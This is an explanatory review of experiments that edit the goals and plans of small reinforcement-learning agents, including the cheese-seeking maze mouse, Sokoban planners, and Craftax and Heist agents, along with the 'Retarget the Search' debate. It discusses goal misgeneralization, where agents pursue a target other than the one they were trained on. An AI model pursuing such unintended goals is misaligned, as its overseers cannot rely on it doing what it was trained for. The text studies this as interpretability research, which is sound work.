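Adding u at every step often drew the mouse to the corner. In seed 0, for example, the unedited mouse settled in a dead end well below the corner, while the edited mouse reached it. Adding half of u in this maze had only a minor effect, and adding five times u did little more than adding it once. At 20 times u, the move probabilities broke down. The effect was usually weaker in smaller mazes, and in seed 1 the vector had no effect.

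Mini and colleagues suggest that the network keeps track of how much priority to give the corner and that adding u raises this priority. A reader of Turner's write-up proposed that the vector instead changes what the network perceives, making it register an open path to the corner. The reader illustrated this with a deliberately oversimplified formula for what the mouse pursues:

score = x + y + 10 (if the mouse finds the cheese)

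x and y are the mouse's distances from the left and the bottom of the maze. Suppose the furthest square the mouse can reach towards the top right is at (24, 16), which scores 40, and the cheese is at (18, 14), which scores 32 + 10 = 42. The mouse goes for the cheese. If it registers a path to the corner at (24, 24), which scores 48, it goes there instead, although the formula is the same.

A change of priority can produce the same choice. If x + y counts one and a half times as much, the original square at (24, 16) scores 60 and the cheese scores 48 + 10 = 58, so the mouse again heads for the top right. The researcher can test the two explanations by subtracting the vector. If the vector raises the priority of reaching the top right, subtracting it should make the mouse less inclined to go there, whereas if it signals an open corridor, subtracting it in a maze without such a corridor should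 have no effect.

In fact, subtracting u had almost no effect. The results for the two vectors then follow the same pattern:

| Edit | What the maze contained | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract cheese vector | Cheese | Mouse mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add cheese vector | Cheese | None |
| Add top-right vector | No corridor to the corner | Mouse often goes to the corner |
| Subtract top-right vector | No corridor to the corner | None |

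Each vector had an effect only when it contradicted what was in the maze. This favours the perceptual explanation of both vectors, although the 6 by 6 agent is an exception because it did respond to extra cheese signal.

The arithmetic supports the same explanation for the top-right vector. When the mouse is on its starting square, or any other square far enough from the corridor, adding u produces exactly the activations that the network would compute if the corridor were open. The edit must therefore affect the mouse there just as a real corridor would, and Grietzer had already observed that a real corridor attracts it. The edit could work without changing the mouse's priorities, although it depends on the mouse already having some tendency to go to the top right.

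Another participant in the discussion of Turner's results argued that the network probably uses information about the path to compute some measure of the corner's attraction. Subtracting from that measure should have an effect whether or not there is a path. So the failure of subtraction suggests that the edited layer represents the path more than the attraction. Subtracting a vector computed at a later layer might make the mouse less inclined to go to the corner.

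The asymmetry could also come from the steps that replace negative numbers with zero. If an activation is 0 before such a step, adding 2 changes the result to 2, while subtracting 2 leaves it at 0. This may not be the full explanation, because residual connections bypass some of these steps. The same participant suggested adding gradually larger positive and negative multiples of u and recording how activations in the next few layers change, to find where the asymmetry first appears.

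Two further experiments would test the perceptual explanation more directly. Subtracting u in a maze where the corridor is open should make the mouse behave as if it were closed. Adding the cheese vector in a maze without cheese should draw the mouse towards an empty square. On the starting square, both outcomes follow from the arithmetic alone, so only measurements made after the mouse has moved would be informative.

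### Transfer and combination

The top-right vector also works in mazes other than the one it came from. Turner used the vector from seed 0 to send the mouse to the corner in seed 2. In seed 28, it seemed to make the mouse go up and then right, without quite reaching the corner. He was surprised that the vector transferred, because he thought a motivation to go to the corner might be closely tied to information about a maze's walls.

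In one of the failures, Turner took a vector from the small maze of seed 1 and added it in the larger maze of seed 60, and the mouse navigated competently to the middle. The game places small mazes in the centre of the image and surrounds them with wall, so the top-right corner of a small maze lies near the middle of a large one. A signal that marks an opening at a fixed place in the image would send the mouse there, as would one that marks that place as a destination, but a general goal of going to the top right would not.

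Turner also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time. The mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. Mini and colleagues were surprised that the two edits did not interfere. This is less surprising if each vector mainly changes what the network registers in one part of the maze. The cheese vector changes activations around the cheese, and the top-right vector changes those around the new corridor. If these areas are far apart, the combined edit gives roughly the activations for a maze with an open corridor and no cheese. Cheese close to the corner would be a harder test, because both vectors would change many of the same activations.

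## Editing the route instead of the target

An edit can change an agent's behaviour without changing what the agent perceives or pursues. It may alter the agent's planned route, or only the signal for its next move. Such an edit is hard to recognise in the cheese maze, which has no loops, so a mouse that turns the other way at a fork is heading somewhere else. In a game with two routes to the same outcome, an agent can switch routes and still reach it.

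Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, made an agent switch routes in Sokoban, a puzzle game. The agent moves around walls in an 8 by 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. It cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

Unlike the mouse, this agent has a memory. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three convolutional layers, each with a cell state that carries information from one step to the next. The network runs through all three layers three times before each move. Each cell state contains 32 numbers for every square of the board.

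The network behaves as though it plans, even though its designers gave it no planning procedure and no separate model for predicting the results of its moves. For example, it solves more levels if the researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gives it more time to compute.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would record two things about each square. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction. The second is whether it will push a box off the square and, if so, which way. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The researchers let the agent play 3,000 episodes and labelled every square according to what happened afterwards. They then trained linear probes to predict the labels from the 32 numbers at that square. For each value k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, wₖ, and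 computes

scoreₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of numbers at the square, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The probe predicts the value with the highest score.

These probes did far better than probes that received the board. The cell state therefore holds information about future moves that a simple classifier cannot get from the board. (In the Craftax agent, probes on the raw observation were accurate too.) The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. Some arrows are wrong, but the mistakes usually disappear over the next few steps.

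A network can hold information without using it, so the researchers also tried rewriting the arrows.

### Forcing the long way round

To make the network represent a square as having the value k, Bush and colleagues added the probe's own weights to the cell state at that square:

g′ = g + wₖ

Adding wₖ to g raises the score for k by ‖wₖ‖², the sum of the squares of the weights. For example, with two numbers instead of 32, let g = (1, 0.5) and wₖ = (3, 4). The score starts at 3 + 2 = 5. After the edit, g′ is (4, 4.5) and the score is 12 + 18 = 30, an increase of 3² + 4² = 25.

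The researchers tested the edit in two sets of levels in which the agent can take a short or a long route. In one set, all the boxes and targets are in the same part of the board, and the agent can walk there by either route. In the other, three boxes are already next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to a target by either route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. The researchers designed 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected each one to make eight versions, giving 200 levels per type.

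At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares of the short route. They also added a direction vector to one square at the start of the long route until the agent stepped onto that square or pushed the box off it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to about the same size.

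| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probes | Agent's path, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did better in every comparison, but random vectors also worked surprisingly often. For the agent's path at layer 3, the standard deviation across the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one must have diverted the agent in a large share of levels while others hardly ever did. Apparently, almost any disturbance along the short path can sometimes send the agent the other way. The box result at layer 3 is better evidence that the content of the edit matters, because random vectors almost never worked there.

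The size of the edit also mattered. When Bush and colleagues multiplied the vectors by a small number, the plan did not change. When they multiplied them by a large number, success fell again, probably because the activations were off-distribution. Editing more squares of the long route helped when the vectors were small and hurt when they were large.

### Why solving the level matters

In the successful cases, the boxes still reached the targets, so the agent kept its goal, in the sense of the outcome it brings about, and the competence to reach it. If the edit had removed the goal, the agent would have had no reason to finish the level. If it had hidden the boxes or targets, the agent could hardly have pushed every box into place. An edit like the one to channel 55, which sends the mouse to a new square and away from its cheese, would have changed where the boxes ended up.

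The researchers also marked only one square, at the start of the new route, and the network had to compute the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the probes' arrows follow the long route four steps after the edit begins.

One remaining perceptual explanation is that the edit made the agent register a false wall across the short route. The agent never steps onto a wall, so every wall square has the label "never", and the "never" vector may partly mean "there is a wall here". An agent that registered a false wall would also take the long route. When the researchers put a real wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode, the agent formed a new plan around it.

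Leaving out the "never" vector and editing only the start of the long route reduced success sharply for the agent's own path but much less for the box's route. A false wall is therefore a poor explanation for the box edits, which could often work by marking a direction alone, but it could explain part of the effect on the agent's path. Comparing the readings of a wall-detecting probe before and after the edit would test this directly.

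Another set of levels shows how easily a planning failure can look like the wrong goal. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. The agent pushes the first box onto the nearby target, which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. It failed all 200 levels this way, as if it cared only about the nearest target. But it solved the vast majority when it had a few extra steps to compute before moving.

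Bush and colleagues could also get the agent to solve levels of this kind without extra time by adding a vector for either stepping into the corridor or pushing the first box out of the way. The edit supplied a part of the plan that the network had not yet worked out, and the agent completed the rest. An agent whose only goal was to reach the nearest target would have had no use for that part. At layer 2, the corridor vector was highly successful, while the box vector did no better than a random vector. At layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the corridor vector.

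### Harder levels and a more careful edit

All of these levels were handmade to have a clear choice of route. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on another DRC agent in standard levels from the hardest set. They found that they needed a more precise edit. If h is the list of activations and p the probe's weights for the chosen direction, the edit is

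h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h · p)

This raises the score to a chosen level, α, and does nothing if the score is already higher. With the earlier numbers, h = (1, 0.5), p = (3, 4) and α = 10, the edited list is (1.6, 1.3), which scores 10. Adding the whole vector would have raised the score to 30. The researchers also set the scores for the other directions to zero.

They measured how often an edit changed the agent's action in the intended way. The "best case" column counts an edit as successful if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without getting a box stuck in an obvious way.

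| What the probe predicts | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's moves | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The plan for the boxes evidently guides the agent much more than the other signals do. Changing the next target (last row), which would be closer to retargeting than to changing a route, had hardly any effect. But the next-target probe was also the least accurate of the four, so it may have missed the signal that the network uses.

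The gap between the two columns has more than one possible cause. The agent tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box into a position it could not be recovered from, possibly because the network was still checking the new move against the rest of the level. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest that the network may have malfunctioned because they edited only one square at a time, so the activations for other squares still described the old plan and contradicted the edit.

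After an edit that had imposed a worse plan ended, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. The edit therefore had not lastingly changed the agent's goal, although the network's memory could have preserved such a change. This is weaker evidence that the goal stayed the same than the agent solving a level while the edit is still running, because a temporary change of goal would also end when the edit did.

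### From arrows to a mechanism

A probe can find a signal without showing how the network produces it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied how the same kind of agent builds a route. They could read much of the plan from single channels, without probes. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers by hand and labelled 59 as path channels.

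They first tested whether these channels store the plan. At each step, they set a channel's value from the previous step to zero and let the network recompute it from the current image and the other channels. This removes the channel's memory but still lets it respond to the board. Resetting the 59 path channels this way cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also reset 37 randomly chosen path channels, which cut the share by 41.3 percent.

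They then overwrote channels to force a different move in 10,000 situations. Four channels, one per direction, carry the next move to the network's final layers, and editing them worked 99.7 percent of the time. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3 percent of the time. The higher figure is weaker evidence about planning because those four channels are almost the network's output. Changing them is close to choosing the move by hand and may leave the plan further back in the network untouched.

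According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and targets and extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. If two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. They tested these steps with separate edits:

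- **Competition.** In a level with two equally good routes, they set to zero the weights that connect the "down" and "right" channels. Both routes then stayed active instead of one suppressing the other.
- **Walls.** They turned the negative activations at a wall into positive ones. In one level, the network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a larger test drawn from 512 levels, the edit stopped a blocked route from fading in 85.1 percent of cases for channels that hold distant moves, and in 48.9 percent for channels that hold moves in the near future.
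- **Route length.** They filled in most of two routes in the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, so that each was two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the shorter one won.

In the wall edit, the researchers left the wall in the image and changed only its effect on the route. The agent then planned as if the wall were not there. Calling the agent "blind to the wall" would describe this plan well enough, but it would wrongly imply that the edit changed the agent's perception.

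The test of route length suggests that the network has no separate preference for short routes. The agent normally takes them because their two ends meet sooner. An observer would naturally see such a preference as part of the agent's goal, since it usually takes short routes and each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The test used a single level, but the researchers had predicted the result from their account of the mechanism.

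Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers extend what the agent can do. On boards much larger than those used in training, the route signal fades before it reaches the destination. The researchers took the weights that maintain and extend this signal and multiplied them by 1.2. This raised the size of the largest zigzag level the agent could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. For boards of this size, a probe has to replace the network's final layers, which accept only the original size. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on one 40 by 40 level got stuck in a loop. The fading signal had limited the agent's capability, so its failures on large boards were not evidence of a different goal.

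Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and connections in four more networks trained with different random seeds. Their account does not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small change to the shape of an obstacle sometimes changes the plan.

Finding a signal seems easier than finding an edit that uses it. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without showing them the earlier results of Bush and colleagues. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings from that work, but they were better at training probes than at changing the agent's behaviour. They also failed to discover that the agent searches for a plan from both ends.

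### A misleading "go up" signal

The direction channels in the maze network's last convolutional layer also guide the mouse's moves, but nobody has shown that they represent a whole route. Channel 121, the "go up" channel, is active only around the mouse's position. Its activations added up to 36.7 in a maze where the path to the cheese led up and 1.9 in one where the path led right.

Like channel 73, this channel misleads the mouse when the cheese is outside its training region. At decision squares where the total was above 30, the mouse still went up about 95 percent of the time, but this usually did not lead to the cheese. The final layers respond to the channel as they did in training, when following it led to the cheese.

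Setting the channel to zero raised the mouse's success rate from 40 to 52 percent when the cheese was in the bottom-right corner. In 15.7 percent of the mazes only the edited mouse found the cheese, but in 3.5 percent only the unedited one did.

The edited mouse reaches the cheese more often, but the edit may not have repaired its goal. Losing an upward push would help in these mazes even if the mouse's priorities had not changed. Mazes with the cheese in the top-left corner would help to separate the two explanations. The mouse should do better there too if the edit made it care more about cheese, but worse if the edit only removed the upward push.

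Channel 55 still tracks the cheese outside the training region, so the fault does not look like a failure to detect it either. A mistaken belief about the way to the cheese is harder to rule out. Activity in channel 121 could mean "the way to the cheese is up", which is often false in unfamiliar mazes, or "go up", which is an instruction and cannot be true or false. Zeroing the channel cannot distinguish these readings, because the mouse loses the same push either way.

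Channel 121 probably carries a next-move signal, and the fault probably arises in earlier layers, where the route to the corner often overrides the route to the cheese. The network may assign value to the corner itself, which would be a fault in the goal, or it may have learned a way of finding routes that works only when the cheese is near the corner, which would be a fault in planning. Zeroing channel 121 blocks one effect of the fault but doesn't show which of these is the cause.

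## What would count as editing a goal

Setting channel 121 to zero helped the mouse reach its cheese, but the success rate couldn't show whether the edit had changed what the mouse pursues. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. Researchers can therefore agree about everything an edited agent did and still disagree about whether its goal changed. They can use an agent whose goal is directly visible as a standard. If they know what happens when they change that goal, they can check whether other edits have the same effects.

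### A policy with a goal input

Some agents receive their goal as a separate input. Their policy has the form

π(a | s, g)

which is the probability of action a given the observation s and the goal g. Suppose g is (1, 0) for a red key and (0, 1) for a blue one. At the start of each training episode, the program picks one of the two at random and rewards the agent only for reaching that key. An agent that ignores g will choose the wrong key about half the time, so training pushes the network to use it.

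Changing g from (1, 0) to (0, 1) leaves the maze, the image and the weights unchanged. If the agent now walks to the blue key instead of the red one, the change in g must be the reason. This is a clear goal edit in the second sense of "goal", an internal state that selects an outcome.

However, if the blue key was always on the left in training, the network may have learned to go left whenever g is (0, 1), so the researcher has to move the keys around to find out what g selects. The input g can also be read as a report of which key earns the reward. Formally, s and g together make up one larger observation, and the agent is playing an ordinary game in which that report is part of what it observes. The example is still useful because changing g affects which key the agent heads for without giving it false information about where the keys are.

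*Decision transformer interpretability* examines a related design, the decision transformer, which receives both its observations and the total reward it should go on to collect. The reward input sets how well the agent should do but not which target it should pursue, so changing it tests a goal edit less directly.

The maze network has no goal input, so an edit that changes its goal would have to produce in some other way the effect that changing g has.

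### Four tests for a goal edit

Four tests could show whether an edit has changed g. After the edit, the agent should reach the new target competently, do so from many positions, find another route when its usual one is blocked, and still register the old target.

Requiring competence rules out general damage, such as the random numbers that made the mouse's moves incoherent. But an edit can easily pass this test in a single maze. For example, adding a constant to the score for "up" will take the mouse efficiently to any target at the top of a straight corridor. The same edit fails when the target is to the right, so the agent must also succeed from many positions.

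Testing many positions can also show what the new target is. The top-right vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one, so the vector had marked a place in the image and not the corner of whatever maze the mouse was in. A fair test has to allow for the agent's existing weaknesses, because an edit that made the mouse pursue a square exactly as it pursues cheese would have the same failures. Mini and colleagues note that the retargeted mouse sometimes ignores the edited location, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignores real cheese.

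Blocking an agent's route tests whether it is pursuing a target or repeating a series of moves. The test is impossible in the cheese maze because the maze has no loops, so a wall across the only path makes the target unreachable. The test is possible in Sokoban, where the agent made a new plan when researchers put a wall across its route, but they had not given it a new target first.

The last test is meant to rule out the possibility that the edit made the agent blind to its old target. After researchers subtract the cheese vector, the mouse heads competently for the corner in many mazes, but it would do the same if there were no cheese. A probe could check whether the network still holds information about the cheese, though not whether it uses that information. A behavioural test would make the old target useful for something else. Suppose an edit redirects an agent from a blue key to a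 green one, and the researcher then puts the green key behind a lock that only the blue key opens. An agent that still registers the blue key and can use it as a means will fetch it first, while one that is blind to it will get stuck at the lock.

Passing this last test rules out blindness, but an agent could fail it either because the edit blinded it or because the edit changed its goal. For example, an agent with a goal input might use g in its first layer to filter out every colour except the one it needs. Changing g from red to blue would then erase the red key from all the later layers, even though only the goal had changed.

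| Edit | Competent | From many positions | New route when blocked | Still registers old target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one activation in channel 55 | Often | Mostly near the usual route | Impossible to test | Yes, in ten other channels |
| Subtract the cheese vector | Yes | Usually, with a vector for each maze | Impossible to test | Mostly acts as if it were absent |
| Transplant weights in Craftax | As good as a retrained copy | Yes, over 1,000 episodes | No separate test | No test |

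None of these edits has passed all four tests, partly because nobody designed the experiments with the tests in mind.

### Belief or motivation in channel 55

The best-known disagreement about what such an edit changes concerns channel 55. A reader of the first write-up by Mini and colleagues asked why they described the channel as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it might instead encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. The reader argued that the agent's model of the cheese's location is what should change when someone moves the cheese, and channel 55 changes in this way.

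Turner replied that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is would count, for him, as one way of retargeting its motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a place in the maze, which moves with the cheese if there is any. Channel 55 is part of that computation. He expected every motivation to break down into simple operations that don't individually look like motivation, so someone could ask of each part whether the real motivation lies elsewhere.

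Grietzer described each cheese-tracking channel as a "perceptual gate" to a computation that encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. On this account, a channel both registers the cheese and determines which kind of pursuit follows.

Turner's definition describes where the behaviour comes from, but it is too broad to distinguish changing an agent's goal from blinding the agent. It covers the whole chain from detecting the cheese to moving towards it, so an edit that blinds the mouse to cheese also changes its "motivation". Likewise, in an agent with a goal input, the layers that detect the blue key would count as part of its motivation to reach that key.

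The reader accepted that motivation consists of simple operations and that changing a belief can redirect an agent. But the reader argued that if an agent is capable enough and makes complicated plans, the state of its world model will not map reliably to a kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Other parts of the agent might allow reliable control, and the reader would call those its values. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not give this kind of control. He was more interested in how training forms motivations.

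The mouse is an easy case. It has no memory and the researchers rewrite the marker at every step, so it can't discover that there is no cheese at the target and look elsewhere. A more capable agent might discover this, or it might use the false location in a plan the researchers had not foreseen. Changing g would not create either problem, because it leaves the agent's information about the maze intact.

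Before publishing their results, Turner and his colleagues invited readers to predict them. One reader gave a probability of about 12 percent that an edit could change what the network was trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes, not counting "editing where it perceives the cheese". By that standard, the channel 55 edit may not count as editing a goal.

Another reader suggested repeating the work on Dreamer, an agent that learns a model of its environment and has a separate network for choosing moves. Changing the cheese's position in the model would be a fairly clear edit to a belief, while editing the network that chooses moves might come closer to changing a goal. The reader also gave even odds that such an agent would find the cheese more than 90 percent of the time. If it did, some of the mouse's odd preferences may come from its simple design.

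### Retargeting a search

The values the reader hoped to find would work much like a goal input that the network had built for itself. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, had proposed looking for something similar in AI systems. His proposal, "Just Retarget the Search", is to find the system's internal concept for what people want it to aim at, find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a target, and set that process to aim at that concept.

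The proposal assumes that the system's concepts correspond well enough to human ones for researchers to find or construct the target they want, and that training produces a general-purpose search that can take different targets. If both assumptions hold, the network contains something like g, and the same search will work after someone changes g.

Wentworth argues that retargeting the search would eliminate the inner alignment problem, which is that a trained system may pursue something other than the objective its designers trained it on. The designers would still have to work out which target to choose. He also thinks the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Designers would probably have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, starting when the search was only partly formed.

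*Highlights: Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on Retargeting the Search* collects part of the debate that followed. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the systems that matter would contain such a search. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, and most of its computation would go into generating them. If all ten plans serve the old goal, changing how the network chooses among them may achieve little.

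Wentworth answered that a search doesn't have to try everything. One example is A*, a standard algorithm for finding routes. For each square n, it computes

f(n) = c(n) + h(n)

where c is the number of steps taken to reach the square and h is an estimate of the number still to go. The algorithm always continues from the square with the lowest total. The estimate h, called a heuristic, can come from a simplified version of the problem. If the algorithm ignores the walls of a maze, for example, the distance to the target is a straight line.

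This heuristic works for any target. From a square at (3, 4), the distance to a target at (6, 8) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the target moves to (3, 10), the same formula gives 6. But suppose a network has memorised each square's distance from the top-right corner. Moving the target will not change these distances, so the search will still favour squares near the corner.

Shah expected networks to learn many heuristics of this second kind, because they are efficient for the goal in training. Another participant gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. Someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns would have little use for its rules for judging whether a move helps to win, and would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames.

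Shah and Wentworth eventually realised that they had different systems in mind. Shah meant a network that is, as a whole, a search aimed at one objective. Wentworth meant a system that repeatedly calls a search routine for different subproblems, and he wanted to change only the outermost problem. He compared this to a person whose job is to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice one week and to write an explanation of a funding decision the next. Shah agreed that retargeting might work on such a system, but he still expected search to play a smaller role in practice.

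The maze results support only a small part of the proposal. Researchers can write a target into channel 55, and later layers often steer the mouse towards it. But Mini and colleagues did not identify a search, and the mouse's persistent tendency to head towards the top right looks more like the result of the memorised distances than of the straight-line formula.

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tests Wentworth's idea in Craftax, where an agent has many possible targets. It concludes that the agent had partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" but no long-range reasoning that could be aimed at a new goal. The Sokoban network is a better place to look for search, since Taufeeque and colleagues showed how it builds routes from both ends. However, the Craftax study notes that Sokoban is unsuitable for retargeting, presumably because every level requires the same outcome.

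### An agent trained on two goals in turn

*Looking for goal representations in an RL agent* describes a small agent designed for this kind of test, and loosely defines a goal as whatever determines what the agent is currently searching for. The agent moves around a 4 by 4 grid with three keys and a moving obstacle. In purple phases of training, the purple key earns a reward of nearly 1 and any other key earns 0.1. In blue phases, the blue key earns the high reward. The agent's observation doesn't indicate the phase, so its preference has to change through training.

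Each phase lasted 15 rounds, or about 246,000 steps. By the end of most phases, the agent's average reward was between 0.9 and 0.95, with similar results across ten random seeds. At the start of training, the agent took more than one phase to reach 0.9 on either task. The later switches were faster, so the network must have been reusing something it had learned.

The author suggests that the network has a separate, modular representation of its goal. But the network could instead be reusing its ability to recognise keys and avoid the obstacle, while its preference for one colour is spread over many weights. We would expect fast switching in both cases.

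The author proposes two tests that would be more informative. One is to copy the suspected goal from a version of the network trained on blue into one trained on purple, and see whether the second version then collects blue keys. The other is to edit the network so that it collects yellow keys, which neither training phase rewards highly. Success with yellow would be especially good evidence, because the edit could not simply be restoring a preference from an earlier phase. The author had not yet run either test when describing the project.

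### Several goals that depend on the situation

Shard theory, an informal set of claims developed by Turner, Quintin Pope and others, gives a different account of how agents come to have goals. In this account, training gives an agent several tendencies, called shards, and each becomes active in situations like those in which reward strengthened it. AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety, introduces its interview with Pope by contrasting "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", which is closer to the shard theory view.

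If this is right, there may be no single g to rewrite. An edit could strengthen one shard or change when it becomes active, while the others continue to influence the agent. Such an edit could be a real goal edit and still fail the test of many positions, because a shard affects behaviour only in some of them.

Turner argues that the maze agent's training supports this view. Going to the corner was not enough to earn the reward, because the mouse still had to find the cheese in the region around the corner. Always seeking cheese would have earned the maximum reward, yet the trained mouse often ignores cheese elsewhere in the maze. Turner concludes that the network learned several goals, some of which would not maximise the reward by themselves.

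The argument counts against the idea that training simply selects a goal that maximises reward, but a reader doubted that anyone held this idea so strictly. The argument also doesn't show that the goals are separate inside the network. A single routine could go to the top right and then look for cheese nearby, which would earn the full reward in training.

The behavioural results fit shard theory fairly well. The mouse's choices depend on features of the maze, and Mini and colleagues had used shard theory to predict that straight-line distance to the cheese would matter. They were wrong, though, to expect the mouse to be less likely to choose cheese at decision squares further from the corner. Their first regression gave the opposite sign, which they later attributed to a statistical artefact. They also found that "cheese" and "corner" were too simple a list of the mouse's goals, because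 it sometimes goes to neither.

*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the mouse may instead have one goal, cheese, and rely on direction signals that are accurate only when the cheese is near the top right. It would then seem to switch goals whenever the signals were wrong. Subtracting the cheese vector provides some evidence against this, since the mouse then barely responds to the cheese but still heads for the corner. But it might go there because it has a standing belief that cheese is usually there.

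The Craftax results give better evidence that some agents have separable tendencies. Transplanting weights from two copies at once, each retrained on a different reward, led the agent to mostly pursue both rewards. Across five copies trained on the same reward with different seeds, many of the same weights changed most. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped heavily with those for hunting skeletons, which needs similar skills. The author compares the transplants to strengthening shards. However, some of the weights may improve skills such as fighting rather than make the agent more inclined to fight.

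Brown and Young fitted a single score to each object, and these scores predicted most of their agents' choices without any information about the situation. This result does not necessarily count against shard theory, because they combined 100 episodes for every pair of objects. An agent whose preference depended on distance or position could still choose one object more often overall.

### Moving from the blue key to the green one

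The Heist study, a master's project at the University of Cape Town, examined an agent that must pursue different targets in turn. The agent had mastered the game after about 800 million training steps, with an average reward of 9.99. Since the same channels responded to every object, but at different average levels, the researchers tested whether changing the level would change the agent's target.

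They added the same number, the offset, to every activation in a layer. They used the cross-shaped maze without locks and randomised the objects' positions within the arms. Without an offset, the agent took the blue key first 93 percent of the time. The table shows some of the other first choices they obtained by changing three of the layers.

| Layer changed | Offset | First choice |
|---|---|---|
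| First convolutional layer | Best value tried | Gem, 50% |
| Second of the four layers examined | +0.30 | Red key, 75% |
| Second of the four layers examined | +0.40 | Gem, 12.2% |
| Fourth of the four layers examined | +4.8 | Green key, 94% |
| Fourth of the four layers examined | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |

The offset at +4.8 passes the test of competence, but at more extreme offsets the agent more often collected nothing. It is still unclear whether the offset passes the test of many positions, because moving the objects within the arms doesn't show whether the agent would follow the green key to another arm. Unlike changing a goal input, this method required the researchers to find each number by trial and error. Steering vectors made for particular objects, like the cheese vector, were much less effective here.

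The offset may work because the negative activations that mark places still to visit rise towards zero during play. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected the objects.

When the researchers clamped these activations to zero in some arms of the cross, the agent avoided those arms even after they had shuffled the objects. They needed to clamp only 13 channels, but leaving out just one could reduce the success rate by up to 25 percent.

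Shuffling the objects shows that clamping changes which places the agent will visit, not whether it prefers green keys to blue ones. Zero is close to the normal value for a place where the agent has already collected the object, so the agent may be treating the clamped arms as finished. That would be a false belief about the maze, and the agent's goal of collecting whatever is left could be unchanged.

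### A new goal or a later stage of the game

The offset is ambiguous in a similar way. Adding 4.8 may make the network compute as though the agent had already collected the blue key, so the agent goes for the green key because it comes next. In that case, the edit changed a belief about how far the game has advanced. Alternatively, the level of activation may select the target, in which case the edit changed the agent's goal from the blue key to the green key.

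The normal game can't distinguish these readings, because the keys always come in the same order and the blue key has always gone when the next target is green. This also limits what the study's probes can show, since a probe that appears to detect a green target could equally be detecting that the blue key has gone. The probes identified the current target with 96.6 percent accuracy from the second layer examined and 99.3 percent from the third. The direction of the next move was easiest to read later, with 67.3 percent accuracy in the second of three fully connected layers. The researchers conclude that the network identifies its goal first and then works out how to get there.

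The offsets give mixed evidence that a higher level means a later stage. In the second layer, the red key was the main choice at +0.30, and the gem became more common at +0.40. This fits the idea, because the gem comes after the red key in the game. In the fourth layer, however, subtracting 5.8 led the agent to the red key. This doesn't fit, because a lower level should resemble an earlier stage, and no key comes before blue. The researchers suggest that the signal may somehow wrap around, but they are unsure.

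A third possibility is that the agent's attraction to the gem comes partly from a change in perception. Adding the same number to every activation in the first layer is a little like tinting the whole image, which might make the keys harder to tell apart.

Locks could help separate the two main readings. Suppose the researchers put the green key behind a blue lock and add 4.8. If the agent has the green key as its goal but still registers that it lacks the blue one, it should fetch the blue key and open the lock. If it registers the blue key as already collected, it should go straight to the lock and get stuck. Getting stuck would not be conclusive, because the network might be unable to treat the blue key as a means to another goal.

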